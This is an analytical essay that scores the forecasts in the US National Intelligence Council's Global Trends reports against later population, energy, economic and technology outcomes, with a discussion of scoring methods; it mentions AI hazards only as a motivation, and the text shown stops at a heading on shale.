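# How the US National Intelligence Council's Global Trends Reports Fared, and What Their Record Implies for AI Hazards

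## What the Global Trends reports are and how a forecast is scored

Global Trends was a series of public reports on how the world might change over the following 13 to 19 years. The US National Intelligence Council (NIC), the intelligence community's centre for long-term analysis, published seven of them between 1997 and 2021, and the series ended in 2025. They cover population, energy, technology, economics, war and the standing of the United States. Four of the reports covered periods that have now ended (in 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025), so anyone can compare them with what happened. A government that wants early warning of hazards from artificial intelligence (AI) would probably use the same methods as the council, chiefly expert workshops, trend analysis and scenarios, so it would help to know how well they worked.

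### The council, its readers and its methods

The council dates from 1979. *Who We Are*, an archived web page of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), describes it as a bridge between the US intelligence agencies, which ODNI oversees, and policymakers. It is small. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Intelligence Council* (2011) lists a chairman, three other senior staff and about fifteen National Intelligence Officers, each responsible for a region such as Africa or a subject such as science and technology.

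The council's main product is the National Intelligence Estimate. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New DNI Directive on the National Intelligence Council* describes an Estimate as the agencies' authoritative written judgment on a question of national security. Global Trends has a lower standing. In the 2017 and 2021 editions, the council told readers that the text was its own thinking and did not represent the coordinated view of the intelligence community. A wrong forecast in those editions should therefore be attributed to the council rather than to the agencies as a whole.

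The council writes the reports for a new administration. According to World Politics Review's *How to Read the National Intelligence Council’s Latest Global Trends Report*, the council finishes its work before anyone knows who has won the presidential election, releases the report afterwards as a baseline for the winner, and avoids explicit recommendations. The report contains no classified material because, as Gregory Treverton, then the council's chairman, explained in the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* (2017), secrets are little help in seeing more than a year or two ahead. He thought it more useful to talk to a great many people.

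The National Intelligence Council built *Global Trends 2015* (2000), or GT 2015, around "drivers", large forces such as demography or technology that analysts expect to shape events. In September and October 1999 it brought several dozen specialists to two workshops, where they named the drivers and the main regional trends, then wrote four scenarios that combined the drivers in different ways. The council lists thirteen conferences that fed the report, on subjects from migration to warfare in the far future, with partners such as the RAND Corporation and the Naval War College. National Intelligence Officers contributed sections, a few drafters merged them, and in October 2000 outside readers, including the political scientist Joseph Nye, discussed the draft with the council. The finished report has seven drivers: population, natural resources, science and technology, the world economy, governance,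 conflict, and the role of the United States.

The National Intelligence Council consulted a wider group of people for nearly every edition. *Global Trends 2010* (1997) came out of conferences at the National Defense University in autumn 1996. In the foreword to *Global Trends 2025* (2008), Thomas Fingar, then the council's chairman, recalled that the first edition had relied mainly on the intelligence community's own experts, that *Global Trends 2015* had added outsiders who were mostly American, and that the 2004 edition had involved six seminars on five continents. The council circulated drafts of *Global Trends 2025* over the internet and drew on detailed modelling for *Global Trends 2030* (2012). For the 2017 edition, its staff visited more than 35 countries and took ideas from over 2,500 people.

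All this consultation makes the forecasts harder to score. The council described many of its judgments in GT 2015 as a distillation of diverse views, so a single sentence may summarize a wide spread of opinion, and readers can't tell from it who disagreed or by how much.

| Edition | Published | Horizon year | Title | Horizon passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GT 2010 | February 1997 (limited); November 1997 (public) | 2010 | *Global Trends 2010* | Yes |
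| GT 2015 | December 2000 | 2015 | *Global Trends 2015: A Dialogue About the Future With Nongovernment Experts* | Yes |
| GT 2020 | December 2004 | 2020 | *Mapping the Global Future: Report of the National Intelligence Council's 2020 Project* | Yes |
| GT 2025 | November 2008 | 2025 | *Global Trends 2025: A Transformed World* | Yes |
| GT 2030 | December 2012 | 2030 | *Global Trends 2030: Alternative Worlds* | No |
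| GT 2035 | January 2017 | About 2035 (no year in title) | *Global Trends: Paradox of Progress* | No |
| GT 2040 | March 2021 | 2040 | *Global Trends 2040: A More Contested World* | No |

ODNI's *NIC Releases Global Trends* (2017) dates the sixth edition to 9 January 2017, eleven days before the new president took office. The seventh is dated March 2021, but Intelligence Community News' *NIC releases Global Trends report* says the public first saw it on 8 April.

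The three later editions allow only interim checks, some of which are already due. *Global Trends 2040* (2021) cites a projection that the number of devices connected to the internet would rise from 10 billion in 2018 to 64 billion by 2025. The 2017 edition has an annex of five-year forecasts for each region, and that period ended in early 2022.

### What kinds of statement the reports contain

A Global Trends report mixes very different kinds of sentences, often on the same page. Much of the disagreement over how well the series did comes from treating them alike. GT 2015 has examples of every kind.

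Projections are the easiest to check because they give a quantity for a future date. The council put world population in 2015 at 7.2 billion, up from 6.1 billion in 2000. A scorer needs only a reliable count to calculate the percentage error. But the wording affects whether a projection can be proved wrong. Within a few lines, the council wrote that India's population "will grow" to more than 1.2 billion, that Pakistan's "probably will swell" to about 195 million, and that Russia's "may drop" to as low as 130 to 135 million. A later census could contradict the Indian projection but not the Russian one, because "may" allows for any outcome.

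Most of the text consists of verbal judgments without numbers or probabilities. A typical one is "Regional tensions over water will be heightened by 2015", which can be scored once somebody decides which regions count and what heightened tension looks like. Other judgments are harder to score. The council also wrote that the risk of war among developed countries "will be low", which is consistent with both fifteen years of peace and a war, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Some judgments are conditional, such as the forecast that Japan, Italy and Spain would lose population unless birthrates or immigration rose dramatically. If immigration rises dramatically, the forecast is void rather than wrong, so the scorer has to decide what "dramatically" means.

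Sometimes the council said that it did not know. For example, it could not tell whether cyber warfare would "ever evolve into a decisive combat arm". No event could prove such a statement false, but a reviewer can still ask whether the council was unsure about the things that turned out to matter.

The four scenarios in the appendix are stories, and the council did not present any of them as its forecast. In one, called "Post-Polar World", the American economy stagnates, US troops leave Europe, and a dispute between China and Japan leads to the brink of a major war. It makes no sense to score a single scenario as right or wrong. Asking whether any part of the set resembled the real 2015 is reasonable, but it is a weak test because four loosely described scenarios will nearly always contain something that matches.

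The last kind of forecast is the low-probability shock. GT 2015 has a box of eight "significant discontinuities", or sharp breaks from the trends in the main text, including the collapse of the alliance between the United States and Europe. The council would deserve some credit if the alliance collapsed, but nobody can say how much, because it gave none of the eight a probability. The alliance's survival would not count as an error.

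So only the projections, and the verbal judgments definite enough to be proved wrong, can be scored. The council expected its accuracy to vary by subject, and the record can test that expectation. In GT 2015 it claimed fairly high confidence for demography and natural resources, where it had mostly extended existing trends. It called its judgments on technology, economic growth, governance and conflict more speculative, because they depended on decisions that people had yet to make.

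### Whether scoring is fair

The council has repeatedly denied making predictions. Fingar described GT 2025 as "more a description of the factors likely to shape events than a prediction". GT 2040 states in its foreword that its goal is "not to offer a specific prediction of the world in 2040". In 2017 the council took the year out of the title because a year suggested false precision. If taken strictly, these disclaimers would make it impossible to check any report in the series.

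They do not fit the text very well. GT 2015 contains hundreds of sentences built on a plain "will", with no hedge attached. The executive summary of GT 2025 opens with the claim that the international system "will be almost unrecognizable by 2025", and a table a few pages earlier sorts the council's claims into "relative certainties" and "key uncertainties". An author who labels a claim relatively certain has invited readers to see whether it held. The council's parent office has used the language of forecasting too: the headline under which ODNI (2012) announced GT 2030 called its contents "projections". And the disclaimers came later than the series did. In GT 2010 the council set out to present the "most likely consequences" of global trends, and it left out surprises on the ground that real discontinuities are rare. (The Asian financial crisis began in July 1997, between the limited printing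 of that report and the public one.)

A better objection is that a forecast of trouble can look like a miss because policymakers heeded it and prevented the trouble. Fingar told readers of GT 2025 that if they disliked where events were heading, they would have to change the trajectory. The objection applies to some of the judgments about conflict or nuclear proliferation, where American policy might have made the difference, and a scorer should check those for evidence that somebody acted. It does not excuse a wrong figure for world population or oil demand, which no reader of the report could have changed very much.

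Fingar also held that preparing the report mattered as much as the report itself, because the work fed ideas into other analysis. He may well be right. A score measures only accuracy, so a report that scores poorly can still have been worth writing.

### How to score a forecast

Reviewers first have to choose which statements to check, using a rule set before anyone looks at the outcomes, such as "every sentence in the overview that gives a number for 2015." Without a rule, the verdict depends on which statements the reviewer prefers to quote. For example, the page of GT 2015 that gives a world population of 7.2 billion also gives a population of 38.7 million for South Africa, down from 43.4 million in 2000, because of AIDS. Two reviewers could quote the page accurately and still reach opposite conclusions about it if one quoted only the world figure and the other only the South African figure.

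Each chosen statement then needs a resolution criterion, the rule that decides whether it came true. For world population, the criterion must specify a source (such as the United Nations estimate for mid-2015), which revision of it to use, and how close the forecast must be to count as right. The revision matters because the UN revises its figures for past years as well as future ones. For "heightened" tensions over water, the criterion might compare the number of violent incidents between named states with the number in the 1990s. People can argue with any such criterion, but they will argue much more honestly before the scorer looks up the answer. Some statements will turn out to have no clear answer, and the scorer should report how many instead of dropping them.

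Many forecasts come true because they were easy, so a list of hits and misses is of little use without something to compare it with. The usual comparison is a baseline forecast, a crude prediction that requires no expertise, such as "nothing changes" or "the trend continues". In the 2017 edition, Treverton conceded that expecting tomorrow to resemble today is "usually the safest bet on the future until it is not".

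World population shows how a baseline works. Assuming no change from 2000 gives 6.1 billion people in 2015. GT 2015 put the current growth rate at 1.3 percent a year, and fifteen more years at that rate gives 6.1 × 1.013¹⁵, or about 7.4 billion. The council expected growth to slow to around 1 percent and forecast 7.2 billion. Barring a catastrophe, this forecast will be more accurate than "no change", so beating that baseline shows little skill. The forecast beats the simple trend only if the true figure is below about 7.3 billion.

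For events, as opposed to quantities, the natural baseline is the base rate, which is how often that kind of event has happened before. GT 2025 listed as a key uncertainty whether the world would complete a shift away from oil and gas by 2025, and noted elsewhere that a change from one type of fuel to another has happened at most once a century. A rate of once a century gives roughly a one-in-six chance over the 17 years from 2008 to 2025. A forecaster would start from that figure and adjust it for whatever was special about the period.

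When forecasts come with probabilities, a scorer can grade them with the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is the baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing about the events.

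The squaring penalizes misplaced confidence. A forecaster who always says 0.8 has to be right 65 percent of the time to match one who always says 0.5. If 80 percent of the events happen, the average score falls to 0.16. Over many forecasts, forecasters do best by stating the probability they actually believe, because shading it in either direction makes the expected score worse. Base rates also affect the score. If a kind of event occurs one time in ten, a person who says 0.1 every time will average 0.09, which looks impressive but takes no skill.

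Global Trends uses "will" where a Brier score needs a probability, so anyone scoring the series has to choose a number for the word. Suppose seven of ten "will" statements come true. Always saying 0.5 would score 0.25, and lower is better. The ten statements score 0.30 if "will" means certainty, 0.25 if it means 90 percent, and 0.21 if it means 70 percent, so the choice determines whether they do worse or better than the baseline. This is the main argument behind later proposals that the council attach probabilities to its judgments. Until it does, the honest way to score the reports is to count hits and misses and compare the count with a baseline.

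Counting hits and misses can mislead because statements in one report tend to fail together. GT 2015 forecast that world growth would return to the high levels of the 1960s and early 1970s, and many of its regional judgments depend on that forecast. One deep recession could make a dozen of them wrong. Twelve misses with a single cause are weaker evidence of bad judgment than twelve independent misses. Similarly, a run of hits in a calm decade is weaker evidence of good judgment than the same number of independent hits.

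The hardest problem in scoring is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable than it was, or a vague warning as more exact, once the outcome is known. The eight discontinuities in GT 2015, published in December 2000, include the formation of an international terrorist coalition with anti-Western aims and access to weapons of mass destruction. That reads as a warning after 11 September 2001, but at the time it was one line in a box that also listed a strategic alliance of China, India and Russia and an Asian rival to the International Monetary Fund, all under a note that the main text described likelier trends. Taken literally, the line did not come true on 11 September, since the attackers used hijacked airliners.

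The bias also works against forecasters, because a crash or war that nobody predicted looks obvious a few years later. A scorer can limit the bias by writing the resolution criterion from the text alone and applying it to every item in the box, including the forgettable ones. But anyone scoring a report from 2000 today knows about the attacks, so a loosely worded warning about a famous event deserves less weight than a dated numerical forecast about something unremarkable.

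## Numerical projections checked against later statistics

GT 2015 contains enough figures to score, and the table below covers thirteen of its projections. Five were closer to the outcome than an assumption of no change after 2000, six were further from it, and two themselves forecast no change. Twelve of the thirteen concern population or energy, the kind of subject on which the National Intelligence Council had claimed fairly high confidence.

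The list includes the world and national totals on the opening page of the council's population chapter, its main claims about world energy, its forecast of economic growth, and two cities from its map of megacities. The population outcomes are calculated from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), an annual compilation that BP used to publish. It lists energy supply both in total and per head, so dividing the total by the per-head figure gives the population. For the world in 2015, 523.8 billion gigajoules divided by 70.12 gigajoules a head gives 7.47 billion people. The Russian figure is less exact than the others. The city outcomes are UN estimates from the 2010s, and the economic growth rates come from the World Bank. The outcomes for total energy, gas and nuclear power are rounded because statisticians convert different fuels into common units in different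 ways.

A plus sign means the council's forecast was too high. All errors in the change use the council's own figure for 2000 as the starting point.

| Projection | 2000 | Forecast for 2015 | Outcome | Error in level | Error in change | Was "no change" closer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population (billions) | 6.1 | 7.2 | 7.47 | −4% | −20% | No |
| India (billions) | 0.9 | Over 1.2 | 1.33 | −10% | −30% | No |
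| Pakistan (millions) | 140 | About 195 | 218 | −10% | −29% | No |
| South Africa (millions) | 43.4 | 38.7 | 56.7 | −32% | Wrong direction | Yes |
| Russia (millions) | 146 | 130–135 | About 145 | −7% to −10% | Fall far too large | Yes |
| Lagos (millions) | 12.2 | 24.4 | 12–13 | Roughly double | Almost no rise from the 2000 figure | Yes |
| Mumbai (millions) | 16.9 | 27.4 | 19–21 | +30% to +44% | 2.5 to 5 times the actual rise | Yes |
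| Oil demand (million barrels a day) | 75 | Over 100 | 93.4 | +7% | +36% | No |
| Total energy demand (2000 = 100) | 100 | Almost 150 | 136–140 | +7% to +10% | +25% to +39% | No |
| Gas use (2000 = 100) | 100 | Over 200 | About 143 | +40% | More than twice the actual rise | Yes |
| Nuclear energy use (2000 = 100) | 100 | 100 | About 100 | About 0 | About 0 | Same forecast |
| Real oil price (2000 = 100) | 100 | No substantial rise | 134 | −25% | Missed a rise of a third | Same forecast |
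| World economic growth (% a year) | About 3 in the 1990s | Over 5 | About 3 | About 2 points too high | Forecast a speed-up that did not come | Yes |

### Population

The council's fifteen-year projection of world population was only 4 percent too low, but the simple trend, which gives about 7.4 billion, was closer because growth slowed less than the council expected. The result does not depend on the choice of UN revision, since the simple trend is also closer to the UN's lower estimate of about 7.35 billion, made in 2015 for that year.

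The council's projection that India would have "more than 1.2 billion" people was technically correct. The error in its projected increase is harder to interpret because the starting figure of 900 million looks like a slip. India passed one billion at about the time the council was writing, so much of the 30 percent shortfall in the table comes from a wrong number for 2000, which the council could have looked up. Pakistan is a clearer error, since the council projected an increase of 55 million people and the country added about 78 million.

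The populations of the world and of every country in the table turned out higher than the council forecast. For Russia, the council appears to have assumed that the population would keep falling by the same number each year, or to have borrowed a projection that did. Deaths exceeded births there by almost a million a year around 2000. Fifteen years at that rate, with no immigration, would have reduced the population from 146 million to about 132 million, the middle of the forecast range. But the gap between deaths and births had closed by about 2013, and migrants from other former Soviet republics replaced much of the loss. Even in 2025 Russia had 144 million people, according to the Energy Institute. The council deserves some leniency because it wrote only that the population "may drop" that far, and its chapter on Eurasia attributed the range to Russian experts.

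The council forecast that Spain's population would shrink unless immigration rose dramatically. The country took in millions of immigrants, and its population grew by about 6 million. Immigration on that scale would count as a dramatic rise on almost any test, so migration voided this forecast too.

The council's worst miss for any country was South Africa, where it forecast that AIDS would cut the population by 4.7 million. The population grew by 13.3 million. The usual explanation is HIV treatment. Combination therapy already existed in 2000 but cost over $10,000 a year per patient. Generic manufacturers cut the price to a few hundred dollars from 2001, South Africa began a public programme in 2004, and the United States paid for treatment across Africa through PEPFAR, launched in 2003. The council had qualified its forecast with the phrase "in the absence of a major medical breakthrough",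 but the change was a fall in the price of existing drugs. In its biotechnology chapter, it had assumed that new medical advances would remain costly through 2015 and mainly reach the West and the rich elsewhere, an assumption that failed for HIV drugs within months.

Treatment can't explain the whole error, though. The forecast was 18 million people too low, and a little over 3 million South Africans were taking HIV drugs in 2015. Even if all of them would have died without the drugs, that accounts for less than a fifth of the gap. Immigration since 2000 might account for another 2 or 3 million. The forecast also started from a population figure that later counts showed was too low, which might account for about as many again. That leaves roughly half the gap unexplained.

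South Africa had around a million births a year. For its population to fall by 4.7 million over fifteen years, as forecast, about 1.3 million people would have had to die each year. In 2006, the worst year of the epidemic and before treatment had reached most patients, the country registered about 600,000 deaths. The forecast therefore required either a collapse in births or twice the peak number of deaths. Anyone checking the draft in 2000 could have calculated the 1.3 million figure and asked whether it was plausible.

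PEPFAR is also relevant to the objection that good warnings prompt action that prevents what they predict. American policy did help keep people alive, and officials who had warned about AIDS may deserve some of the credit. But the success of that policy explains only the part of the error that was due to treatment.

### Cities

The council projected that Mumbai and Lagos would be the second and third largest cities in 2015, behind Tokyo. Neither came close to the forecast. The council put Lagos's population in 2000 at 12.2 million, but the UN later cut its estimate for that year to about 7 million. Lagos then grew to about 12 million by 2015. A forecaster who started from the council's figure and assumed no growth would have been almost exactly right about the 2015 population, but wrong about the city's growth.

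These two cities are not typical of the map. The council projected 23.4 million people for Shanghai, and the UN's later estimate for 2015 was within a few hundred thousand of that. A reviewer who chose Shanghai as the example would form a very different opinion of the same table. The map also omits Delhi, although the council set out to show cities with more than 10 million inhabitants. LuminoCity3D's online map *World City Populations 1975* puts Delhi at 30.2 million in 2025, up 12.3 million since 2000, which implies that it already had about 18 million people when the council published.

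City population forecasts are hard to score because there is no agreed definition of where a city ends. The council projected that Jakarta would have 21.2 million people in 2015. The UN's older estimates, which stopped near the administrative boundary, put the city's 2015 population at about 10 million, roughly half the forecast. *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (UN DESA, 2025) adopted a new method, the "Degree of Urbanization", which sorts all settled land into cities, towns and rural areas by a common standard. By this method Jakarta is the largest city in the world, with nearly 42 million people in 2025 (United Nations, 2025). Ten years of growth could not explain the difference. The same projection looks far too high or far too low depending on where the boundary lies, and the council did not say which boundary it meant.

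The council's forecast for Lagos, 24.4 million people in 2015, was wrong by either method. Bansal notes in *World Urbanization Prospects* that the UN's 2018 edition projected the city would reach that same figure in 2035, twenty years later, and that the 2025 edition projects 16.2 million in 2050.

### Oil and other energy

The council expected oil demand to rise from roughly 75 million barrels a day to more than 100 million, but it reached 93.4 million. If 100 million counts as the forecast, the council predicted an increase of 25 million barrels a day. The actual increase was 18.4 million, so the council overshot by 36 percent. Its forecast of total demand was only 7 percent too high, but that total includes the 75 million barrels a day the world was already burning, and it took no skill to predict that this would continue.

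Write S for the starting value, F for the forecast and A for the actual value:

Error in level = (F − A) / A

Error in change = (F − A) / (A − S)

The second error equals the first multiplied by A / (A − S). For oil, the multiplier is 93.4 / 18.4, or about 5, so a 7 percent error in the level becomes a 36 percent error in the change. The multiplier grows as the actual change shrinks, so forecasts of slow-moving quantities nearly always look accurate when a reviewer compares only the levels.

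The size of the error also depends on the data used. BP's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2011) puts demand in 2000 at 76.6 million barrels a day rather than 75 million. From that starting point, demand rose by only 16.8 million, and the council overestimated the increase by 49 percent. Adding biofuels to the 2015 figure raises it to 95.7 million and reduces the overestimate to 31 percent. With any of these figures, the forecast was too high but still closer than a forecast of no change. In the Energy Institute's series, demand first passed 100 million barrels a day in 2018 with biofuels and in 2023 without them.

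The council's projection was nearly on course until 2007. It required oil demand to grow by 1.9 percent a year, and demand grew by 1.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2007, according to BP's figures. At that pace, demand would have reached about 99 million barrels a day in 2015. But demand fell in both 2008 and 2009, during the financial crisis. By the end of 2009 it was almost 5 million barrels a day below the earlier path, which is most of the eventual shortfall. The fall came in the rich countries. Demand in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, was lower in 2010 than in 2000, while demand elsewhere had risen by 44 percent.

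The projection for total energy demand has a similar error. The council expected energy use to grow by nearly 50 percent and population by 18 percent, which implies a rise of about 27 percent in energy use per person. The actual rise per person was between 11 and 14 percent, but the world had more people than the council expected, which partly offset the error in the total.

The council's weakest energy forecast was for gas. The council wrote that gas use would more than double, "mainly stemming from the tripling of gas consumption in Asia". Asia burned only about an eighth of the world's gas in 2000. Tripling that would have added about a quarter to the world total, so most of the forecast increase would have had to come from elsewhere. World use rose by a little over 40 percent, so a forecast of no change would have been closer. The council also expected gas to grow faster than any other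 source of energy, but coal grew much faster, mostly because of China.

The nuclear forecast was almost perfect, although little happened as a forecaster in 2000 would have pictured it. World nuclear output rose until the middle of the decade, dropped after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, when Japan shut its reactors, and ended up about where it had started. The forecast counts as correct under any scoring rule, but it is probably weak evidence of the council's forecasting skill.

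The council expected no substantial rise in real oil prices, and whether it was right depends heavily on the year used for comparison. Brent crude, a standard benchmark, averaged $28.50 a barrel in 2000 and $52.39 in 2015, according to the Energy Institute. US consumer prices rose by about 38 percent over the same period, so the real increase was about a third. The real price was two and a half times its 2000 level in 2014, but only about a tenth above it in 2016. The council set no threshold for "substantial", but averaging over all the years from 2001 to 2015 seems fairer than choosing a single year. That average is nearly double the 2000 price in real terms, which makes the forecast a miss. The higher price also helps to explain why oil demand was lower than forecast.

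The council's forecasts of where energy would go were more accurate. It expected Asia to replace North America as the largest energy-consuming region, and by 2015 China alone used 118 exajoules, more than all of North America used even in 2025. It also forecast that by 2015 three-quarters of Persian Gulf oil would go to Asia and only a tenth to Western markets. In BP's trade figures for 2010, Asia already took 75 percent of Middle Eastern oil exports, but the United States, Canada and Europe together still took 22 percent, about twice the share the council had forecast for the West.

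### Economic growth and the later editions

The council forecast that world growth would "return to the high levels" of the 1960s and early 1970s. By the World Bank's figures, annual growth was a little over 5 percent in those years and about 3 percent from 2001 to 2015. Over fifteen years, an economy growing 5 percent a year doubles in size, while one growing 3 percent a year becomes 56 percent larger. A forecast that growth would continue at its 1990s rate would have been about right.

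The council qualified this forecast by listing five "potential brakes" on growth, the first of which was a sustained downturn in the American economy. It also warned that a sustained financial crisis could undo its optimism. Both happened. The forecast looks better on the International Monetary Fund's measure, which weights countries by what their money buys at home and so gives fast-growing China a larger share of the total. By this weighting, the world economy grew by about 5 percent a year from 2004 to 2007, so the council had a fair case until the crisis, as it had with oil. Even on that measure, growth over the whole period averaged under 4 percent.

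The misses on growth, total energy and oil are not independent, because the council derived its energy forecast from "sustained global economic growth". When growth fell short, so did demand for oil.

The council's next edition, *Mapping the Global Future* (2004), was more modest and more accurate. It projected that the world economy would be about 80 percent larger in 2020 than in 2000, which requires growth of only 3 percent a year. According to World Bank figures, the economy was about 77 percent larger by 2019 and about 70 percent larger in 2020, after the pandemic had shrunk it. The council also expected income per person to rise by about half, but it rose by roughly a third, partly because population again grew faster than forecast.

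The next two editions also underestimated population. GT 2025 projected that the world's population would grow from 6.8 billion in 2009 to around 8 billion in 2025. The United Nations puts the 2025 figure at 8.2 billion, so the projected level was 2 or 3 percent too low and the projected increase about 15 percent too small. GT 2030 projected about 8.3 billion people in 2030. The United Nations (2024) put the population at 8.2 billion in 2024, and it is growing by about 70 million a year, so it will reach 8.3 billion roughly four years early.

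The most quoted economic forecast in the series is about the size of China's economy, and the council changed its dates considerably. In 2004 it reproduced a Goldman Sachs projection that China's economy would overtake that of the United States around 2040. In GT 2025 it wrote that China would have the world's second largest economy by 2025 if current trends persisted. China reached second place in 2010, two years after publication, so the forecast was correct but much too slow. GT 2030, published in 2012, put the date for overtaking the United States more than a decade earlier than the 2004 projection, with China "probably" becoming the largest economy "a few years before 2030".

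That last forecast looks wrong at market exchange rates. China's economy was about three-quarters the size of the American one in 2021 and a little under two-thirds in 2024. To draw level by 2028, it would have had to grow about 12 percent a year faster than the American economy, in dollars, for four years. Measured by purchasing power, China overtook the United States in the middle of the 2010s, more than ten years before the council's date. Whether the forecast was too early or too late therefore depends on which measure the council meant.

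The council probably extended recent experience each time. In 2012 China had just come through the financial crisis far better than the United States, and projecting that gap in growth forward would have given a date in the 2020s for China's economy to become the larger of the two. The older Goldman Sachs date may turn out closer, but nobody will know for some time.

### How much of the score belongs to the council

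Many of these numbers came from outside the council. It credited its city projections to the National Geographic Society and the United Nations, its map of water supplies to the Stockholm Environment Institute, and its Russian range to Russian experts. Daniel Yergin of Cambridge Energy Research Associates, a leading oil historian, commented on the final draft. A low score for the Lagos projection therefore reflects on the demographers of the 1990s as well as the council.

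Those demographers have continued to make large revisions. In 2024 the United Nations reported that it expected 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it had a decade earlier, a cut of 6 percent. The Lagos figures have changed by a much larger percentage in only seven years. If the best available source is this uncertain, the council could hardly have avoided some error when it borrowed from it, and building its own population model would probably have led to larger errors.

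But the council chose which figures to borrow and what to conclude from them. It could have printed a range for South Africa instead of a single number, and it could have noticed that its gas forecast did not add up. These choices affected more than one line in a population chapter, since the council also cited the interplay of disease and demography in its Africa chapter as a main reason to expect the continent's "increasing international marginalization".

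The numerical projections also cover the less important part of the report, such as India's population exceeding one billion, which a president could have learned without the council. The questions that mattered most to its readers were about war, terrorism and the behaviour of governments, and the council gave no figures for these. It wrote that the likelihood of an attack on the United States or its forces with weapons of mass destruction would increase by 2015, but did not give a starting or final level. It named the financial crisis that would make its growth forecast wrong, but did not estimate its probability. Even if all thirteen projections had been correct, they would have revealed very little about how well the council could forecast such events.

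## Technology judgments checked against later events, including artificial intelligence

The council often identified technologies that later mattered, such as the mobile internet and cheap batteries. It was much worse at judging how soon they would arrive and what people and governments would do with them. It also missed the American shale boom. For most of the series, the reports mentioned artificial intelligence only as a component of robots, if at all.

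Few of the technology judgments contain numbers, so most can't be scored by percentage error as the population and oil demand forecasts were. Each judgment instead gets separate grades for direction (whether the technology developed roughly as the council described), timing (whether it did so by the horizon year) and consequence (whether it had the effect on society, the economy or war that the council expected). A single grade would hide the difference between methane hydrates, which nobody managed to sell, and the Chinese internet, which grew as forecast but had the opposite political effect to the one expected.

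### What GT 2015 expected

GT 2015 has about three pages on science and technology, and other technology judgments appear throughout its chapters on energy and conflict. Seven of the judgments are specific enough to discuss.

| Judgment in GT 2015 | Direction | Timing | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless internet through hand-held devices | Right | Mostly right | Right |
| Large numbers of low-cost, low-altitude satellites | Right | Too early | None by 2015 |
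| Beijing's control of information "sharply reduced" | Right on internet use | Right on internet use | Wrong |
| Custom drugs for people with particular genes | Right | Right | Small and costly, as expected |
| Nanomaterials for rapid drug discovery | Partly right | Too early | Mainly other uses |
| Hydrates "used increasingly as fuels" | Wrong | Wrong | None |
| Whether cyber warfare would become decisive | Left open | Left open | Still open |

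The forecast of hand-held wireless internet was the best of these. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, and by 2015 the world had more than 7 billion mobile subscriptions and about 3 billion people online. The council also noted that poor countries were skipping landlines, and they continued to do so. But hand-held wireless internet was fairly easy to forecast in December 2000. More than 10 million people in Japan were already using the internet on their phones through the i-mode service, so a forecaster who merely assumed that the trend would continue would have done as well.

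The council also made the riskier forecast that satellites would carry part of this traffic. Iridium, the first company to run a large network of low satellites for telephone calls, had gone bankrupt sixteen months before publication, and its planned competitor Teledesic gave up in 2002. No cheap mass network existed in 2015. SpaceX launched the first sixty satellites of its Starlink internet service in May 2019 and had more than 8,000 in orbit by late 2025. The forecast counts as a miss for 2015, its horizon year, but it described 2025 far better than most people would have in 2000.

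The council correctly expected China to lead the developing world in using information technology, and by the end of 2015 the country had nearly 700 million internet users. But it was seriously wrong to write that Beijing's capacity to control the content of information was likely to be "sharply reduced". The government filtered traffic at the network's international gateways, blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009 and later Google, and made Chinese internet companies responsible for what their users posted. Censors tolerated a fair amount of complaining about officials but deleted calls to gather. The police also gained a record of who said what to whom online.

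The council had held this view since the first edition, GT 2010, which said that communications would "thwart government efforts to control the flow of information". In both editions it seems to have assumed that more information would mean less control, without considering how a government with money and engineers might respond. A defender could point out that Chinese citizens could read and say far more in 2015 than in 2000. In 2011, for example, users of the microblog Weibo spread news of a fatal train crash near Wenzhou faster than officials could suppress it. Such evidence would support, at most, a claim that government control was "somewhat reduced".

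A similar idea proved more accurate for the Middle East. The council listed "the sudden rise of a Web-connected opposition" among the developments that might change individual countries there. Ten years later, protesters in Tunisia and Egypt organized partly through Facebook, and both presidents fell. The council deserves a little credit, but it had written only that such a development "might" matter, and the same list included the emergence of enlightened leaders.

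The council was roughly right about medicine. It expected genetic knowledge to help doctors prescribe custom drugs, and by 2015 they had several, mostly for cancer. The drug ivacaftor, which American regulators approved in 2012, treats cystic fibrosis only in patients with particular mutations (about one in twenty-five at first). It cost about $300,000 a year, which fits the council's expectation that new treatments would stay expensive, though the same assumption failed for HIV drugs. The council also wrote that new therapies would cure some enduring diseases and counter the trend in antibiotic resistance. A pill that cures hepatitis C did go on sale at the end of 2013, but antibiotic resistance was still spreading in 2015 and few new antibiotics had appeared.

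Genetically modified crops spread about as fast as the council expected, but they did much less for nutrition. GT 2010 anticipated a "fourth agricultural revolution" by 2010, and GT 2015 saw great potential for the crops to feed the malnourished. By 2010 farmers were planting them on well over 100 million hectares, but mostly soya, maize and cotton bred to survive weedkiller or insects. Golden Rice, the best-known crop designed to improve poor people's diets, was still not on farms in 2015.

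The council's main example in nanotechnology was the quantum dot, a tiny crystal whose size determines the colour it glows. It wrote that such materials "could by 2015" transform chemical labelling and speed up drug discovery and blood analysis. Biologists did adopt quantum dots as labels, but drug discovery changed little, and manufacturers found a bigger market in television screens.

Hydrates are ice-like deposits of methane, mostly under the seabed. Japan carried out the first offshore production test in March 2013 and stopped after six days, when sand clogged the well. Nobody was selling the gas on a commercial scale in 2015 or in 2025. The hydrate forecast is the plainest technological error in GT 2015, partly because the council wrote "will" rather than the "could" it used for quantum dots. A simple count of misses therefore penalizes the council for stating its forecasts clearly.

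The council was sensible to leave open whether cyber warfare would become decisive. It expected adversaries to value computer attacks as an option "beyond mere words but short of physical attack" that might also let them stay anonymous. Two later cases fit that description. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges without a bombing. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government admitted responsibility. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. Neither attack decided a war, nor did the hacking that accompanied Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

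### Oil and gas before the shale boom

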